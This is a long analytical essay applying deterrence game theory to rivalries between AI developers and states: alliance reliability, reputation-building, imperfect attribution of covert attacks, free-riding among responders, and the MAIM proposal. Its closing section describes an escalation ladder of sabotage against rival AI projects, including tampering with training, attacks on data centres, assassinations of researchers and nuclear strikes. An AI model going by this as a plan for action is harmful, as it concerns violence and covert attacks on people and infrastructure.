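In the Tripartite Crisis Game, the Challenger can make its demand only of the Protégé. Quackenbush (2006), in *Not Only Whether but Whom*, let it choose its target. Feenstra (2016), in *Three-Level Extended Deterrence*, sets out the moves:

1. The Challenger attacks the Protégé, attacks the Defender or does nothing.
2. The target concedes or resists.
3. If the target resists, its ally joins the fight or stays out. If the ally stays out, the result is a war between the Challenger and the target.
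4. If the ally joins, the Challenger backs down or presses on, and pressing on means a war against both.

Quackenbush solved the game for players who know each other's preferences and for players who do not. Deterrence is most likely to succeed when the alliance is reliable. But if one ally is more reliable than the other, the Challenger attacks the more reliable one.

If the Defender is reliable, the Protégé is a dangerous target, because a Challenger that attacks it has to fight both allies. If the Protégé is less reliable than the Defender, the Challenger can attack the Defender and probably fight it alone.

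Suppose, using invented figures, that the Challenger gets 60 from the status quo, 70 from a war against one ally and 20 from a war against both. The target always resists, and the Challenger always presses on. If the target's ally joins with probability j, an attack is worth 70 − 50j, so the Challenger stays out only if j is at least 20 per cent whichever ally it attacks.

Suppose the Protégé would help the Defender 10 per cent of the time, and the Defender would help the Protégé 5 per cent of the time. Attacking the Protégé is worth 67.5 to the Challenger and attacking the Defender is worth 65, so the Challenger attacks the Protégé. If the Defender strengthens its commitment until it would help 80 per cent of the time, attacking the Protégé is worth only 30, and the Challenger attacks the Defender instead. The Defender has protected the Protégé by drawing the attack onto itself. If the Protégé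 also raised its chance of helping above 20 per cent, the Challenger would attack neither.

According to Quackenbush, neither ally wants to be the more reliable one, so each has some reason to hold back its commitment. This resembles free-riding among several responders. A two-player model cannot show these incentives, because its Challenger decides only whether to attack.

The example makes the two allies equally attractive as targets. If war against the Defender alone were worth only 50 to the Challenger, the Challenger would never attack the Defender, and the Defender could safely commit itself to the Protégé. This is probably closer to the case of a state protecting a company, since a rival developer would find the state a much harder target. Two developers of similar size that had agreed to defend each other's clusters would have more reason to worry about which of them was more reliable.

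### Using an alliance to restrain a partner

An alliance can make the ally it protects more willing to settle, rather than emboldening it. Fang, Johnson and Leeds, in *To Concede or to Resist?* (2014), use another three-player model to show that allies can influence both Challengers and their targets in ways that often lead to peace. A target's alliances affect both what the Challenger demands and whether the target resists. A target that values its alliance has a reason to listen if its ally wants it to settle.

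If B depends on the state for electricity, chips or security, the state can make future support conditional on B accepting a reasonable settlement. It might, for example, ask B to delay its run while the two developers negotiate. In the Tripartite Crisis Game, by contrast, B can pressure the state by threatening to leave it.

Germany used an alliance in this way in 1879. It promised to defend Austria-Hungary, partly to deter Russia and partly to encourage Austria-Hungary to settle its differences with Russia over the Balkans. By 1881, all three had joined the Three Emperors' League. Zagare and Kilgour count this as a success, although the same alliance had the opposite effect in 1914.

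The difference may be what the protector asks for in return. Germany gave Austria unconditional support in 1914, so Austria could refuse to compromise without losing that support. Conditional support gives the ally, B, a reason to settle, but it can also invite demands from its adversary, A. If A expects the protector to press B into accepting whatever A asks for, A can count on the immediate concession it values most. The protector therefore has to convince B that it will not support a refusal of reasonable terms, and A that it will support a refusal of unreasonable ones.

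## One defender facing many challengers

When a Defender faces many potential Challengers, later ones may learn from how it treated earlier ones, so it has a reason to build a reputation. If several parties could have carried out an attack, each can hope that the Defender will blame someone else.

### The chain-store paradox

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a puzzle about reputation. A chain has branches in 20 towns, each with one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a rival shop. The chain gets a payoff of 5 in a town where the competitor stays out, 2 where it shares the market, and 0 where it starts a price war.

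Backward induction implies that the chain should not fight even the first few competitors, although doing so seems an obvious way to frighten off the rest. The chain will not fight in the last town, because nobody is left to deter, so the last competitor enters. A price war in the 19th town cannot change what happens in the 20th, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same argument applies to every earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter and the chain earns 40. It would have earned 91 if the first 17 had believed a threat to fight them and stayed out.

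Selten found this disagreement between game theory and plausible behaviour disturbing, and thought a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain what people do. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed instead that each player assign its own probabilities to every later choice in the game and work backwards from those. This can produce the intuitive result, but the theory does not explain where the probabilities come from.

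### How a small doubt creates a reputation

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the players rational and changed what they know. In their version, the Challengers think there is a small chance that the Defender is Hard.

Suppose B faces 20 rivals, which decide one after another whether to start a run that B wants to prevent. Everyone knows that these rivals would strike back if B attacked, and each rival sees how B treated the ones before it. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier game with only an Unlimited response. A rival gets 60 if it stays out, 100 if B accepts its run and 20 if they fight. B gets 100 for each rival that stays out, 20 for each run it accepts, and for each fight, 40 if it is Hard or 0 if it is Soft.

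Kreps and Wilson measure the Challenger's payoffs on a scale where the gap between an unopposed challenge and a fight is 1. The Challenger gains b if nobody opposes it and loses 1 − b if the Defender fights. In a single encounter, the Challenger stays out if the chance of a fight is above b, which is one half here, as before. When n encounters are left, including its own, it stays out if

p > b<sup>n</sup>

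where p is the probability it assigns to the Defender being Hard.

The rule comes from working backwards. A Soft B never fights the last rival, so that rival stays out only if p is above 1/2. With two encounters left and p below 1/2, a Soft B would like to scare off the last rival by fighting. But if it always fought, the last rival would learn nothing about its type from a fight and would go ahead anyway. A Soft B therefore fights just often enough that, after a fight, the last rival thinks the probability that B is Hard is 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a fight is then p divided by 1/2, or 2p. The second-to-last rival stays out if 2p is above 1/2, so the threshold for p is 1/4. Each further encounter halves the threshold again.

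Suppose the rivals initially think there is a 1 per cent chance that B is Hard. With eight or more encounters left, a Soft B would certainly fight, so nobody challenges it. With seven left, it would fight most of the time, and the total chance of a fight is 64 per cent, which is enough to deter the rival. With six left, that chance falls to 32 per cent and the rival starts its run.

B therefore deters the first 14 of its 20 rivals without fighting any of them, even though it is almost certainly Soft. A Soft B's expected payoff over the whole series is 1,520, compared with 400 if everyone knew its type.

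Once the challenges begin, B's reputation depends on whether it fights. If B fights the rival that starts its run with six encounters left, the next rival raises its estimate that B is Hard from 1 to about 3 per cent, which makes it indifferent between starting and staying out. If B concedes, everyone concludes that it is Soft, and all the remaining rivals start their runs.

The next table gives the smallest number of encounters that must be left for a Challenger to stay out.

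| Chance that the Defender is Hard | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 1% | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 31 |

When b is one half, making the Defender ten times less likely to be Hard reduces the number of Challengers it deters by only about three. The Challengers' payoffs matter more. If they have a lot to gain and little to lose, so that b is 0.8, a 1 per cent chance of a Hard Defender deters none of the 20 Challengers.

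Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that a similar equilibrium can exist even when every Challenger knows that the Defender is Soft but is unsure whether the other Challengers know it. The Defender may then fight one Challenger to protect its reputation with the others.

### What breaks a reputation

Fighting one Challenger can deter later ones only if they see how the Defender responded. If B's attacks and concessions were completely secret, a Soft B would always concede. A developer that sabotages its rivals covertly has this problem, since the secrecy that protects it from retaliation also hides its resolve. Partial secrecy may weaken deterrence less. If 100 rivals were still to come, B could lose nearly 8,000 by being exposed as Soft, so even a 1 per cent chance of exposure would outweigh the 20 it saves by conceding.

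The Challengers must also believe that the Defender's past behaviour is relevant to their own case. Suppose B once attacked a run because it thought the resulting model would be able to design weapons. A rival training a coding model may decide that the attack is no evidence of how B would respond to its own run. If every rival thought its case was unrelated to the others, p would stay at 1 per cent no matter how often B fought, and all of them would start their runs. Replacing the AI agent that controls B's responses might have a similar effect, because the new agent may not be of the same type as the old one.

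A Defender that cares little about the future will not fight to build a reputation. A Soft B loses 20 by fighting now and gains 80 from each rival it deters later. If B values each encounter at less than a fifth of the one before, even deterring every later rival would not make up for the loss from the first fight.

Reputation is also harder to maintain if the other side has one. Kreps and Wilson find that it makes no difference whether B faces 20 rivals once each or one rival 20 times, provided that everyone knows the rivals' payoffs. It does make a difference if the single rival might be undeterrable, meaning that it prefers fighting to staying out. A rival that B could deter may then keep challenging to look undeterrable, while a Soft B keeps fighting to look Hard, each hoping the other will give way first, as in a game of chicken.

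In a version of this contest with very frequent, small encounters, the starting beliefs determine which side may give way immediately. With the payoffs above and a 1 per cent chance that B is Hard, that side is B if the chance that the rival is undeterrable exceeds 32 per cent. If that chance is 50 per cent, B concedes at the outset 84 per cent of the time. The doubt that protected B from 14 separate rivals therefore gives it little protection against one rival with a stronger reputation.

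The equilibrium also depends on how Challengers interpret a fight. Kreps and Wilson give an example with two encounters, b equal to one half, and a Defender that is two-thirds likely to be Hard. If the second Challenger would take a fight as evidence that the Defender is Soft, even a Hard Defender concedes to the first. They reject this belief as implausible. Once it is excluded, every equilibrium leads to the same behavior as theirs, except in borderline cases. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any result from a long game by choosing the right small doubt about the Defender, and game theory does not help to decide which doubt is realistic.

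### When the Defender does not know who attacked

So far, B has known which rival challenged it. Suppose instead that the challenge is a covert attack on B's cluster that any of several developers could have carried out.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled this problem with cyberattacks in mind. The game has two stages:

1. At most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity and decides whether to use it.
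2. The Defender sees a signal, which may be "nothing unusual" or some evidence of an attack. It then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

The signal includes everything the Defender knows about the incident, such as the systems affected, the location of the servers and the style of the code. It can mislead the Defender in three ways:

- A false alarm suggests an attack when there was none. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but it was a test by hackers working for the party in Michigan.
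- A detection failure hides a real attack. Iran blamed the damage that the Stuxnet worm did to its centrifuges on faulty parts, bad engineering or domestic sabotage.
- A misidentification points to the wrong attacker. In 1998, the United States attributed intrusions into its military networks to Iraq, when the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Retaliating against a guilty party is worth y to the Defender, and retaliating against an innocent one is worth y − 1. The Defender therefore retaliates against a suspect if it is more than 1 − y sure of that suspect's guilt. If y is 0.25, the Defender must be more than 75 per cent sure. The benefit y can include a better reputation, as in the chain-store game, stopping an attack in progress, or satisfying a desire for revenge. Because y is never negative, retaliation would always be credible if the Defender knew who was responsible.

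An attacker gains x from an attack and loses 1 if the Defender retaliates against it. It attacks if

x<sub>i</sub> > Σ<sub>s</sub> [π<sub>i</sub>(s) − π<sub>0</sub>(s)] r<sub>i</sub>(s)

Here π<sub>i</sub>(s) is the chance of signal s if attacker i attacks, π<sub>0</sub>(s) is its chance if nobody attacks, and r<sub>i</sub>(s) is the chance that the Defender retaliates against i after seeing it. The right-hand side is how much an attack raises i's chance of suffering retaliation. If B would retaliate against A 60 per cent of the time after A attacks and 10 per cent of the time when nobody attacks, A attacks if its gain is above 0.5.

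### How one attacker protects the others

The Defender's suspicion depends on who is likely to attack as well as on the forensic evidence. Suppose A and C are equally likely to get an opportunity to attack B, the Defender, and each would use it 30 per cent of the time. B finds traces that appear after 90 per cent of C's attacks and 20 per cent of A's, and never without an attack. B is now 82 per cent sure that C is guilty, so it retaliates if it needs to be more than 75 per cent sure.

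If A becomes more aggressive and uses 60 per cent of its opportunities to attack, the same traces leave B only 69 per cent sure that C is guilty, so B holds back. C is now safer without having changed its behaviour, and it can raise its rate of attack to 40 per cent before B is again sure enough to retaliate.

Baliga and colleagues prove that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and they may attack more. A more aggressive Defender has the opposite effect on all the attackers. These results hold even if the attackers don't cooperate or care about one another.

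Despite this effect, the model always has a single equilibrium. Suspicion of each attacker depends mainly on how often it attacks relative to the others. If they all attacked twice as often, each would be at least as suspect as before, so a general increase in attacks would not make any of them safer. In many models of crime waves, by contrast, extra crimes leave the police with fewer resources for each one, so high and low levels of crime can both be equilibria.

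An attacker can also deliberately hide behind another. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a plausible culprit because it had attacked Sony Pictures. In an extension of the model with one such imitator, more aggressive attackers provide better cover. So do attackers that are easy to detect and identify, because evidence pointing to them is especially convincing.

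### When better information reduces attacks

Baliga and colleagues identify four improvements that never increase attacks in their model:

- The Defender has fewer false alarms.
- It detects more attacks without becoming any worse at identifying who was responsible.
- It detects attacks that it used to miss, and the new evidence never leads it to retaliate against the wrong party.
- It stops detecting attacks by someone whom the evidence would not have implicated strongly enough for retaliation.

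Surprisingly, the Defender can benefit from having less information. Evidence too weak to justify retaliating against the real attacker can still make the Defender less sure about everyone else. If Defender B cannot punish A for certain attacks anyway, B may be better off not noticing them, because it would then not confuse them with C's attacks.

One example in the paper has a single attacker that always has an opportunity to attack and gains 1/3 from doing so. An alarm goes off after 75 per cent of attacks and 25 per cent of the time when there is no attack. The Defender retaliates only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that the alarm is real. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks 25 per cent of the time, just often enough to keep the Defender willing to retaliate. The next table includes the paper's example of a change that backfires and two improvements calculated in the same way.

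| Change | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| False alarms fall from 25% to 12.5% | 14% |
| Detection rises from 75% to 87.5% | 22% |
| A third of detected attacks now carry unmistakable proof | 33% |

Fewer false alarms make each alarm more convincing, so the Defender will retaliate even if attacks are rare. Better detection has the same effect, because the Defender's decision depends on the ratio of real alarms to false ones.

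### When better information leads to more attacks

In the last row of the table, more certainty weakens deterrence. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses. Finding the code after an attack proves that North Korea is responsible, but not finding it makes it more likely that the alarm is false. If attacks still happened 25 per cent of the time, an alarm without the code would be only 40 per cent likely to be real, and the United States would not retaliate.

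The proof appears after only a quarter of all attacks. The attacker loses less on average from retaliation in those cases than the 1/3 it gains from an attack, so it attacks more often. At an attack rate of 33 per cent, an alarm without the code is again 50 per cent likely to be real, and the Defender is willing to retaliate some of the time. The Defender still benefits from making fewer mistakes, but if attacks do enough damage, it would have been better off without the discovery.

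Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the Defender cannot tell who carried them out. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with Iran as the Defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as potential attackers. At any given time, Israel, Saudi Arabia or neither has an opportunity to attack, each with probability one-third. Iran retaliates if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked.

| Who attacked | Chance of no signal | Chance of signal 1 | Chance of signal 2 |
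|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, at first | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after Iran's detection improves | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, throughout | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At first, Israel uses 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50 per cent. Signal 1 makes Iran 76 per cent sure that Israel attacked, and signal 2 proves that Saudi Arabia did. Iran retaliates after either signal, which deters each attacker when it has little to gain.

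Iran then notices the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi ones. Signal 2 now makes Iran only 38 per cent sure that Saudi Arabia was responsible, so it stops retaliating, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. That makes signal 1 less reliable too. Iran's confidence that signal 1 means Israel was responsible falls to 62 per cent, and Israel also starts attacking at every opportunity. The overall chance of an attack rises from 43 to 67 per cent, even though Iran no longer misses any Israeli attacks.

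Both examples assume that the attackers know how good the Defender's information is. If B improved its forensics in complete secrecy, it could only gain. Baliga and colleagues think it more realistic that attackers would know at least something about the change.

### Choosing how to retaliate, and against whom

Giving a defender a milder way to retaliate can also weaken deterrence. Suppose B's only response lowers the target's payoff by 1. It raises B's own payoff by 0.25 if the target is guilty and lowers it by 0.75 if the target is innocent. B then gains a limited response that lowers the target's payoff by 0.2. This raises B's payoff by 0.2 if the target is guilty and lowers it by only 0.1 if the target is innocent. If B is 60 per cent sure who attacked, it now makes the limited response instead of doing nothing. If B is 80 per cent sure, it now makes the limited response instead of the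 stronger one, because a mistake would harm B less, and a guilty target loses 0.2 instead of 1.

The net effect can be more attacks or fewer. In the two-level game, a Limited response was useful because the Defender might lose too much by carrying out a larger one. Here, the Defender may choose the Limited response over one that it would otherwise have made. Adding a more destructive option never increases attacks in the model, but Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out some dangers, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

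A Defender that can commit to a policy in advance should generally promise more retaliation than it would choose after the fact, but not after every signal. In another of the paper's examples, the Defender initially retaliates half the time after both moderate and strong evidence. Under the best policy it could commit to, it retaliates 75 per cent of the time after strong evidence and never after moderate evidence. This policy deters some attacks, so a larger share of the moderate signals are false alarms.

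The Defender should also direct the extra retaliation at attackers whose decisions it will change, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. Additional threats are better aimed at an attacker that is close to indifferent about attacking, and whose attacks are easy to identify, than at one that would strike whatever the Defender did. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, warn that an American policy focused only on China and Russia would tempt other adversaries to be more aggressive. Zagare's advice to concentrate on the Challenger that would move first was for a game in which the Defender always knows who has challenged it.

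The attribution model ends when the Defender retaliates, so it cannot show whether a mistake would lead to a wider conflict. If B wrongly retaliated against C for A's attack, C might strike back, and the fighting could spread to developers not involved in the original incident. Baliga and colleagues suggest that poor attribution might also contain such a conflict, because C might not retaliate if it could not tell who had hit it.

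## Which two-player results survive with more parties

If B has ten rivals, it can treat its interactions with them as separate two-player games only when nothing that happens in one game affects the others, which requires five conditions to hold.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Payoffs separate by pair, so what A and B do to each other does not affect C | C has a reason to join in, and a settlement between A and B may give C a reason to fight |
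| A response to one rival does not use up capacity needed for another | A rival may start its run because B is busy elsewhere |
| B knows who attacked | B's suspicion of each rival depends on how often the others attack |
| Private information is independent across pairs | B's treatment of one rival changes what the others believe about B, and one rival's challenge is evidence about the rest |
| Each bloc acts as one player | Members may restrain one another, drop out or change sides |

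The first condition is especially doubtful for advanced AI. If A's model is dangerous enough for B to consider an attack, it is probably dangerous for C too.

### Settlements that leave someone out

*More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) models three states that disagree about a policy affecting them all. They know everything about one another and can commit to any agreement, so neither of Clifton's two explanations for fighting applies. If they fight, the winner sets the policy, and the chance of winning is proportional to strength.

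Gallop's figures can describe three equally strong developers, X, Y and Z, that disagree about a common limit on training runs. On a scale from 0 (strictest) to 1 (loosest), X wants 0, Y wants 0.5 and Z wants 1. On the same scale, fighting lowers X's payoff by 0.125, Y's by 0.5 and Z's by 0.1.

If only X and Z existed, a fight between them would produce an average limit of 0.5. To avoid the fight, X would accept any limit up to 0.625 and Z would accept any limit down to 0.4, so they could settle anywhere from 0.4 to 0.625. But X could also fight Y, which would produce an average limit of 0.25. If Z stayed out of that fight, X would reject any limit above 0.375. Z would still reject any limit below 0.4, so no limit satisfies both.

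With these figures, Z would join a fight between X and Y, because it does not want them to set the limit without it. Its joining would bring the average result back to 0.5, so X again accepts any limit up to 0.625 and peace is possible. This deterrence can fail. Suppose Y is three times as strong as each of the others and wants 0.1, and fighting lowers X's payoff by 0.1. Z's readiness to join raises the loosest limit X would accept from 0.175 to 0.36, which is still too strict for Z.

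Private information causes fights in the two-player games, but it might prevent one with more parties. Gallop suggests that if no settlement satisfies everyone, peace may depend on a state overestimating the strength of the moderates.

Such cases were rare in Gallop's simulations, where only 75,051 of 6,888,000 combinations of preferences, strengths and costs led to war. That is about 1 per cent, though the share depends on the range of values simulated. Real disputes appear more likely to lead to war, especially when they involve more than two states. About 2 per cent of militarised disputes between two states become wars, compared with 15 per cent of those with more participants, though some of that difference may arise because serious disputes draw in more states.

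The result also depends on what the parties are fighting over. Gallop finds that if three players are dividing something, such as a market, there is always a division they all prefer to war. In *Multilateral War Bargaining*, Krainin likewise finds that three players always avoid war in a one-off game without private information, although the threat of war shapes their alliances.

### More challengers

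Even if all five conditions hold, a Defender with more potential Challengers is more likely to face a challenge. If each of n rivals independently starts a run with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>. This is 19 per cent for two rivals, 41 per cent for five and 65 per cent for ten. To keep the total risk from ten rivals at 10 per cent, the Defender would have to reduce the risk from each to about 1 per cent.

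The rivals' types may be correlated, perhaps because they all depend on the same new technique or use copies of the same AI agent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new technique makes large runs much more valuable. Each rival starts a run with probability 0.55 if it does and 0.05 if it does not, so each still has a 10 per cent chance of starting overall.

With ten rivals, correlation lowers the chance of at least one run from 65 to 46 per cent. But it raises the chance of four or more runs from about 1 to 9 per cent, which matters a great deal if B can respond to only a few. Correlation also means that if B sees one rival start a run, it should raise its estimate of the probability for each of the others from 10 to about 33 per cent.

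### More responders

A may not be easier to deter when several parties want to stop its run, because each of them may leave the job to someone else. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed this problem, in which one volunteer can benefit a whole group but everyone would rather somebody else did it.

Suppose stopping A's run is worth b to each of n parties, and responding costs c, which is less than b. One response is enough. A party that responds gets b − c. A party that waits gets b unless the other n − 1 also wait. If each party waits with probability q, waiting is worth b(1 − q<sup>n−1</sup>). In the symmetric equilibrium, where they all use the same strategy, responding and waiting must be worth the same, so q<sup>n−1</sup> = c/b. The probability that nobody responds is therefore

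q<sup>n</sup> = (c/b)<sup>n/(n−1)</sup>

The next table gives the results when a response costs a quarter of what it is worth.

| Potential responders | Chance that each responds | Chance that nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

Each party's expected payoff is b − c however many others there are, the same as it would get by always responding itself. Splitting the cost equally among those who respond would reduce the chance of no response to 2 per cent with two potential responders and 6 per cent with five.

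The formula predicts people's behavior poorly. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) ran a one-shot experiment with groups of three to about 100 people. A higher cost made people less likely to volunteer in the smallest groups, but not in larger ones, and their willingness to volunteer did not fall steadily as groups grew.

The theory does even worse when the parties differ. Suppose the cost of responding is 10 per cent of the benefit for a strong state and 50 per cent for a weak one. In the mixed equilibrium, each state's behaviour must keep the other indifferent between responding and not responding, so the strong state responds only 50 per cent of the time and the weak one 90 per cent. *Cooperation in an asymmetric volunteer's dilemma game* reports that such counter-intuitive predictions appear to contradict the experimental data. Schelling's idea of focal points, solutions that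 stand out enough for people to converge on them, fits the data better.

In *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, groups coordinated on having the member who would lose least by volunteering do so. Guha (2020) notes that there are also equilibria in which one member volunteers and the others do not. States that wanted to stop A could therefore agree in advance which of them would act. If everyone knows that the chosen state would rather respond than let the run go ahead, A can again be certain of a response.

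### When strength and alliances change over time

The games above are played once, with fixed strengths. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models any number of countries whose military strengths change over time, partly at random, with no private information. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to all of them. A likely reason is that a patient country will accept a one-time loss for a lasting gain. If defeating a temporarily weak rival means losing 15 but gaining 2 a year, the gains make up for the loss after seven and a half years.

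Krainin and Wiseman find that peace among less patient countries is easier to sustain if they are equally strong, or if something preserves the existing inequalities. By contrast, Gallop's simulations show less war when strengths differ more, but they cover a single dispute, so no country has to worry about a rival becoming stronger later. Ruggiero models the size of wars instead and finds that inequality makes them larger, because countries become more willing to fight on the stronger side.

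*Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (Powell, 2017) examines when a third party joins a conflict. In a war of attrition, two sides fight until one gives up. In Powell's model, neither side knows how long the other will last. The third party cares who wins and, if it has taken a side, wants to be on the winning one. It may also gain or lose while the fighting continues, as a company selling security services to two feuding developers might. Powell identifies a "boomerang" effect that tends to make alignments unpredictable and coalitions unstable. A Defender that treats A and its backers as one player may therefore misjudge who will stay on A's side.

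An older dispute is whether a world with two great powers is safer than one with several. Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become less frequent and less intense as the number of powers grew. One argument was that more powers make cross-cutting alliances more likely, so opponents on one issue are partners on another. Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, argued that two powers are safer. Waltz (2000) added that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of powers grows, and that the strength and cohesion of coalitions are hard to estimate. Two powers form one pair, five form 10, and ten form 45.

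It is unclear from history whether two-power systems are safer, because the main evidence that they are is a single case, the Cold War. Krainin and Wiseman find that the number of countries has no consistent effect in their model. Clifton's agenda cites the dispute as a reason for caution about the idea that one dominant AI developer would be safest, even though conflict would be less likely once that developer was dominant.

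### A Defender that is Hard at both levels

In the two-level game with known preferences, B always deters A if B is Hard at both levels. This may not hold if B can respond to only one run at a time. Suppose A and C are both Hard and have A's payoffs from that game. If A starts a run alone, B interferes and A gets 40, so A prefers the status quo, which gives it 60. If both start and B picks one at random to interfere with, each has an even chance of getting 40 or 100, for an expected payoff of 70. So there is one equilibrium in which neither starts and another in which both do.

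B can remove the second equilibrium by announcing that it will always respond to A first. A then stays out, because starting would give it 40 whatever C did. If C started, B would have only C to respond to, so C stays out as well. B has no reason to break its word if it does not care which run it stops.

The announcement works less well if some rivals might be undeterrable. Suppose B ranks ten rivals, who all decide at the same time. Each is independently 10 per cent likely to start no matter what, and can otherwise be deterred. The fifth rival knows there is a 34 per cent chance that B will be busy with one of the first four. Starting is therefore worth 0.34 × 100 + 0.66 × 40, slightly more than the 60 it gets from not starting, so it starts. The five below it know B will be busy, so they start too. B deters only rivals in the first four places, although it is Hard against all ten.

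### A limited option

A limited option can help a single Defender deter A. It may be even more useful when there are several possible responders, because a less burdensome response gives each of them less reason to leave the job to someone else.

Suppose five parties want to stop a Hard A's run, and destroying the project or interfering with it in a limited way would protect them equally well. Destroying it would use up 60 per cent of the benefit a responder gets from stopping the run. In the symmetric equilibrium, there is then a 53 per cent chance that nobody responds. If A gets 25 after an attack and 100 otherwise, starting is worth about 65 to A, so it starts. Limited interference would use up only 25 per cent of the benefit, which lowers the chance that nobody responds to 18 per cent. A gets 40 after interference, so starting is worth about 51 and A stays out. If there were only one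 responder, it would always act, and either response would deter A.

But five uncoordinated parties may also interfere too much. Each responds 29 per cent of the time, so if A starts, there is a 46 per cent chance that two or more will interfere at once. One party might delay the run by two weeks, while three together might ruin it. None would have chosen to cross the threshold, but A could reasonably think they had. Agreeing on a single responder would avoid both this and the free-rider problem.

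In the attribution model, a milder response can weaken deterrence by replacing a stronger one. The case for limited options is therefore strongest when responders know who started the run and have agreed who will respond to it.

### A limited response as a signal

In the earlier signalling example, A's estimate of the chance that B was Hard at the upper level rose from 18 to 75 per cent after B interfered. That calculation assumed that B never interferes if it is Soft at the lower level. But if other rivals are watching, B may interfere even when it is Soft at that level, to build a reputation.

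In that example, B was 77 per cent likely to be Soft at both levels. If half of such Bs also interfered, A's estimate after interference would be only 26 per cent. If two-thirds did, it would be 21 per cent, below the 25 per cent needed to stop a Hard A from escalating. An audience thus gives B more reason to respond but makes the response less convincing to A.

Limited capacity can make B's response a stronger signal. If B has several rivals and uses its only response on A, it shows that it considers A's run more important than the others. But if B interferes only mildly, it may be saving capacity for C, so A should not assume that B is weak.

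Interference by a coalition is harder to interpret. Suppose A learns that each of five members is independently 75 per cent likely to be Hard at the upper level. If all five must agree to retaliate, all five must be Hard. The chance of that is 24 per cent, so a Hard A would escalate. If any member can retaliate alone, the coalition needs only one Hard member. The chance that it has at least one is 99.9 per cent, but each Hard member may wait for another to act.

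## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

States could threaten each other's AI projects much as A and B do in the games above. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (March 2025) proposed organising such threats into a regime they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their concern is superintelligence, or AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to have it might develop weapons that its rivals could not counter, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. If that state lost control of its AI, its rivals would be in danger too. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and a state that foresees this has less reason to make the bid.

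Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the proposal's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A lead of a few months might then grow too large for a rival to close. In the terms used so far, a state that begins a recursion is the Challenger, A, and a state that threatens to sabotage it is the Defender, B. The United States and China could each take both roles.

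MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten sabotage even if nobody organises the threats, and they want governments to make those threats more predictable. A critic can accept the prediction and still think the recommendation is dangerous.

### From espionage to open attack

The proposal includes a ladder of increasingly severe responses. The right-hand column below fits them to the two levels of Kilgour and Zagare's game.

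| Response | What B does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watches the project and perhaps steals the model | Below a Limited response, though theft can reduce A's lead |
| Covert sabotage | Tampers with training so that the model turns out worse | Limited, if A can recover |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disables a data centre or its power supply | Limited if the damage is temporary, otherwise open to dispute |
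| Physical attack | Destroys data centres | Unlimited |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks targets unrelated to AI | Unlimited |

The first physical attack is the most natural threshold, because both governments would recognise it. But physical attacks also vary in severity, and a missile strike on a data centre is still far short of nuclear war. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) lists several possible steps, including frequent assassinations of leading researchers, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across the continental United States. Delaney thinks China is much less likely to take the more extreme steps.

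Some of the proposed safeguards would help keep a conflict from escalating. States would explain in advance which projects they consider threatening and what each kind of attack would mean. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals verify what the computers were doing. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival saw this as a drastic escalation. If a cyberattack can still stop a project, B has less reason to use missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja hope such a regime would last some years, until states could move to one that relied more on verification.

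### What each side does not know

In the earlier games, B knows when A has issued a challenge. Here B may see A building a data centre but not know how close A's project is to a dangerous capability. A knows more than B, but even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

Neither side knows for certain whether sabotage would work. B knows what access it has to A's systems, while A knows what backups it keeps. B cannot easily prove that it has access, because A would then try to shut it out.

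The remaining uncertainties are about the players' types. A does not know whether B would accept retaliation, which depends on whether B is Hard at the upper level. B does not know whether A would stop its project under attack or fight back.

Delaney puts rough numbers on some of this, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
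- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage.
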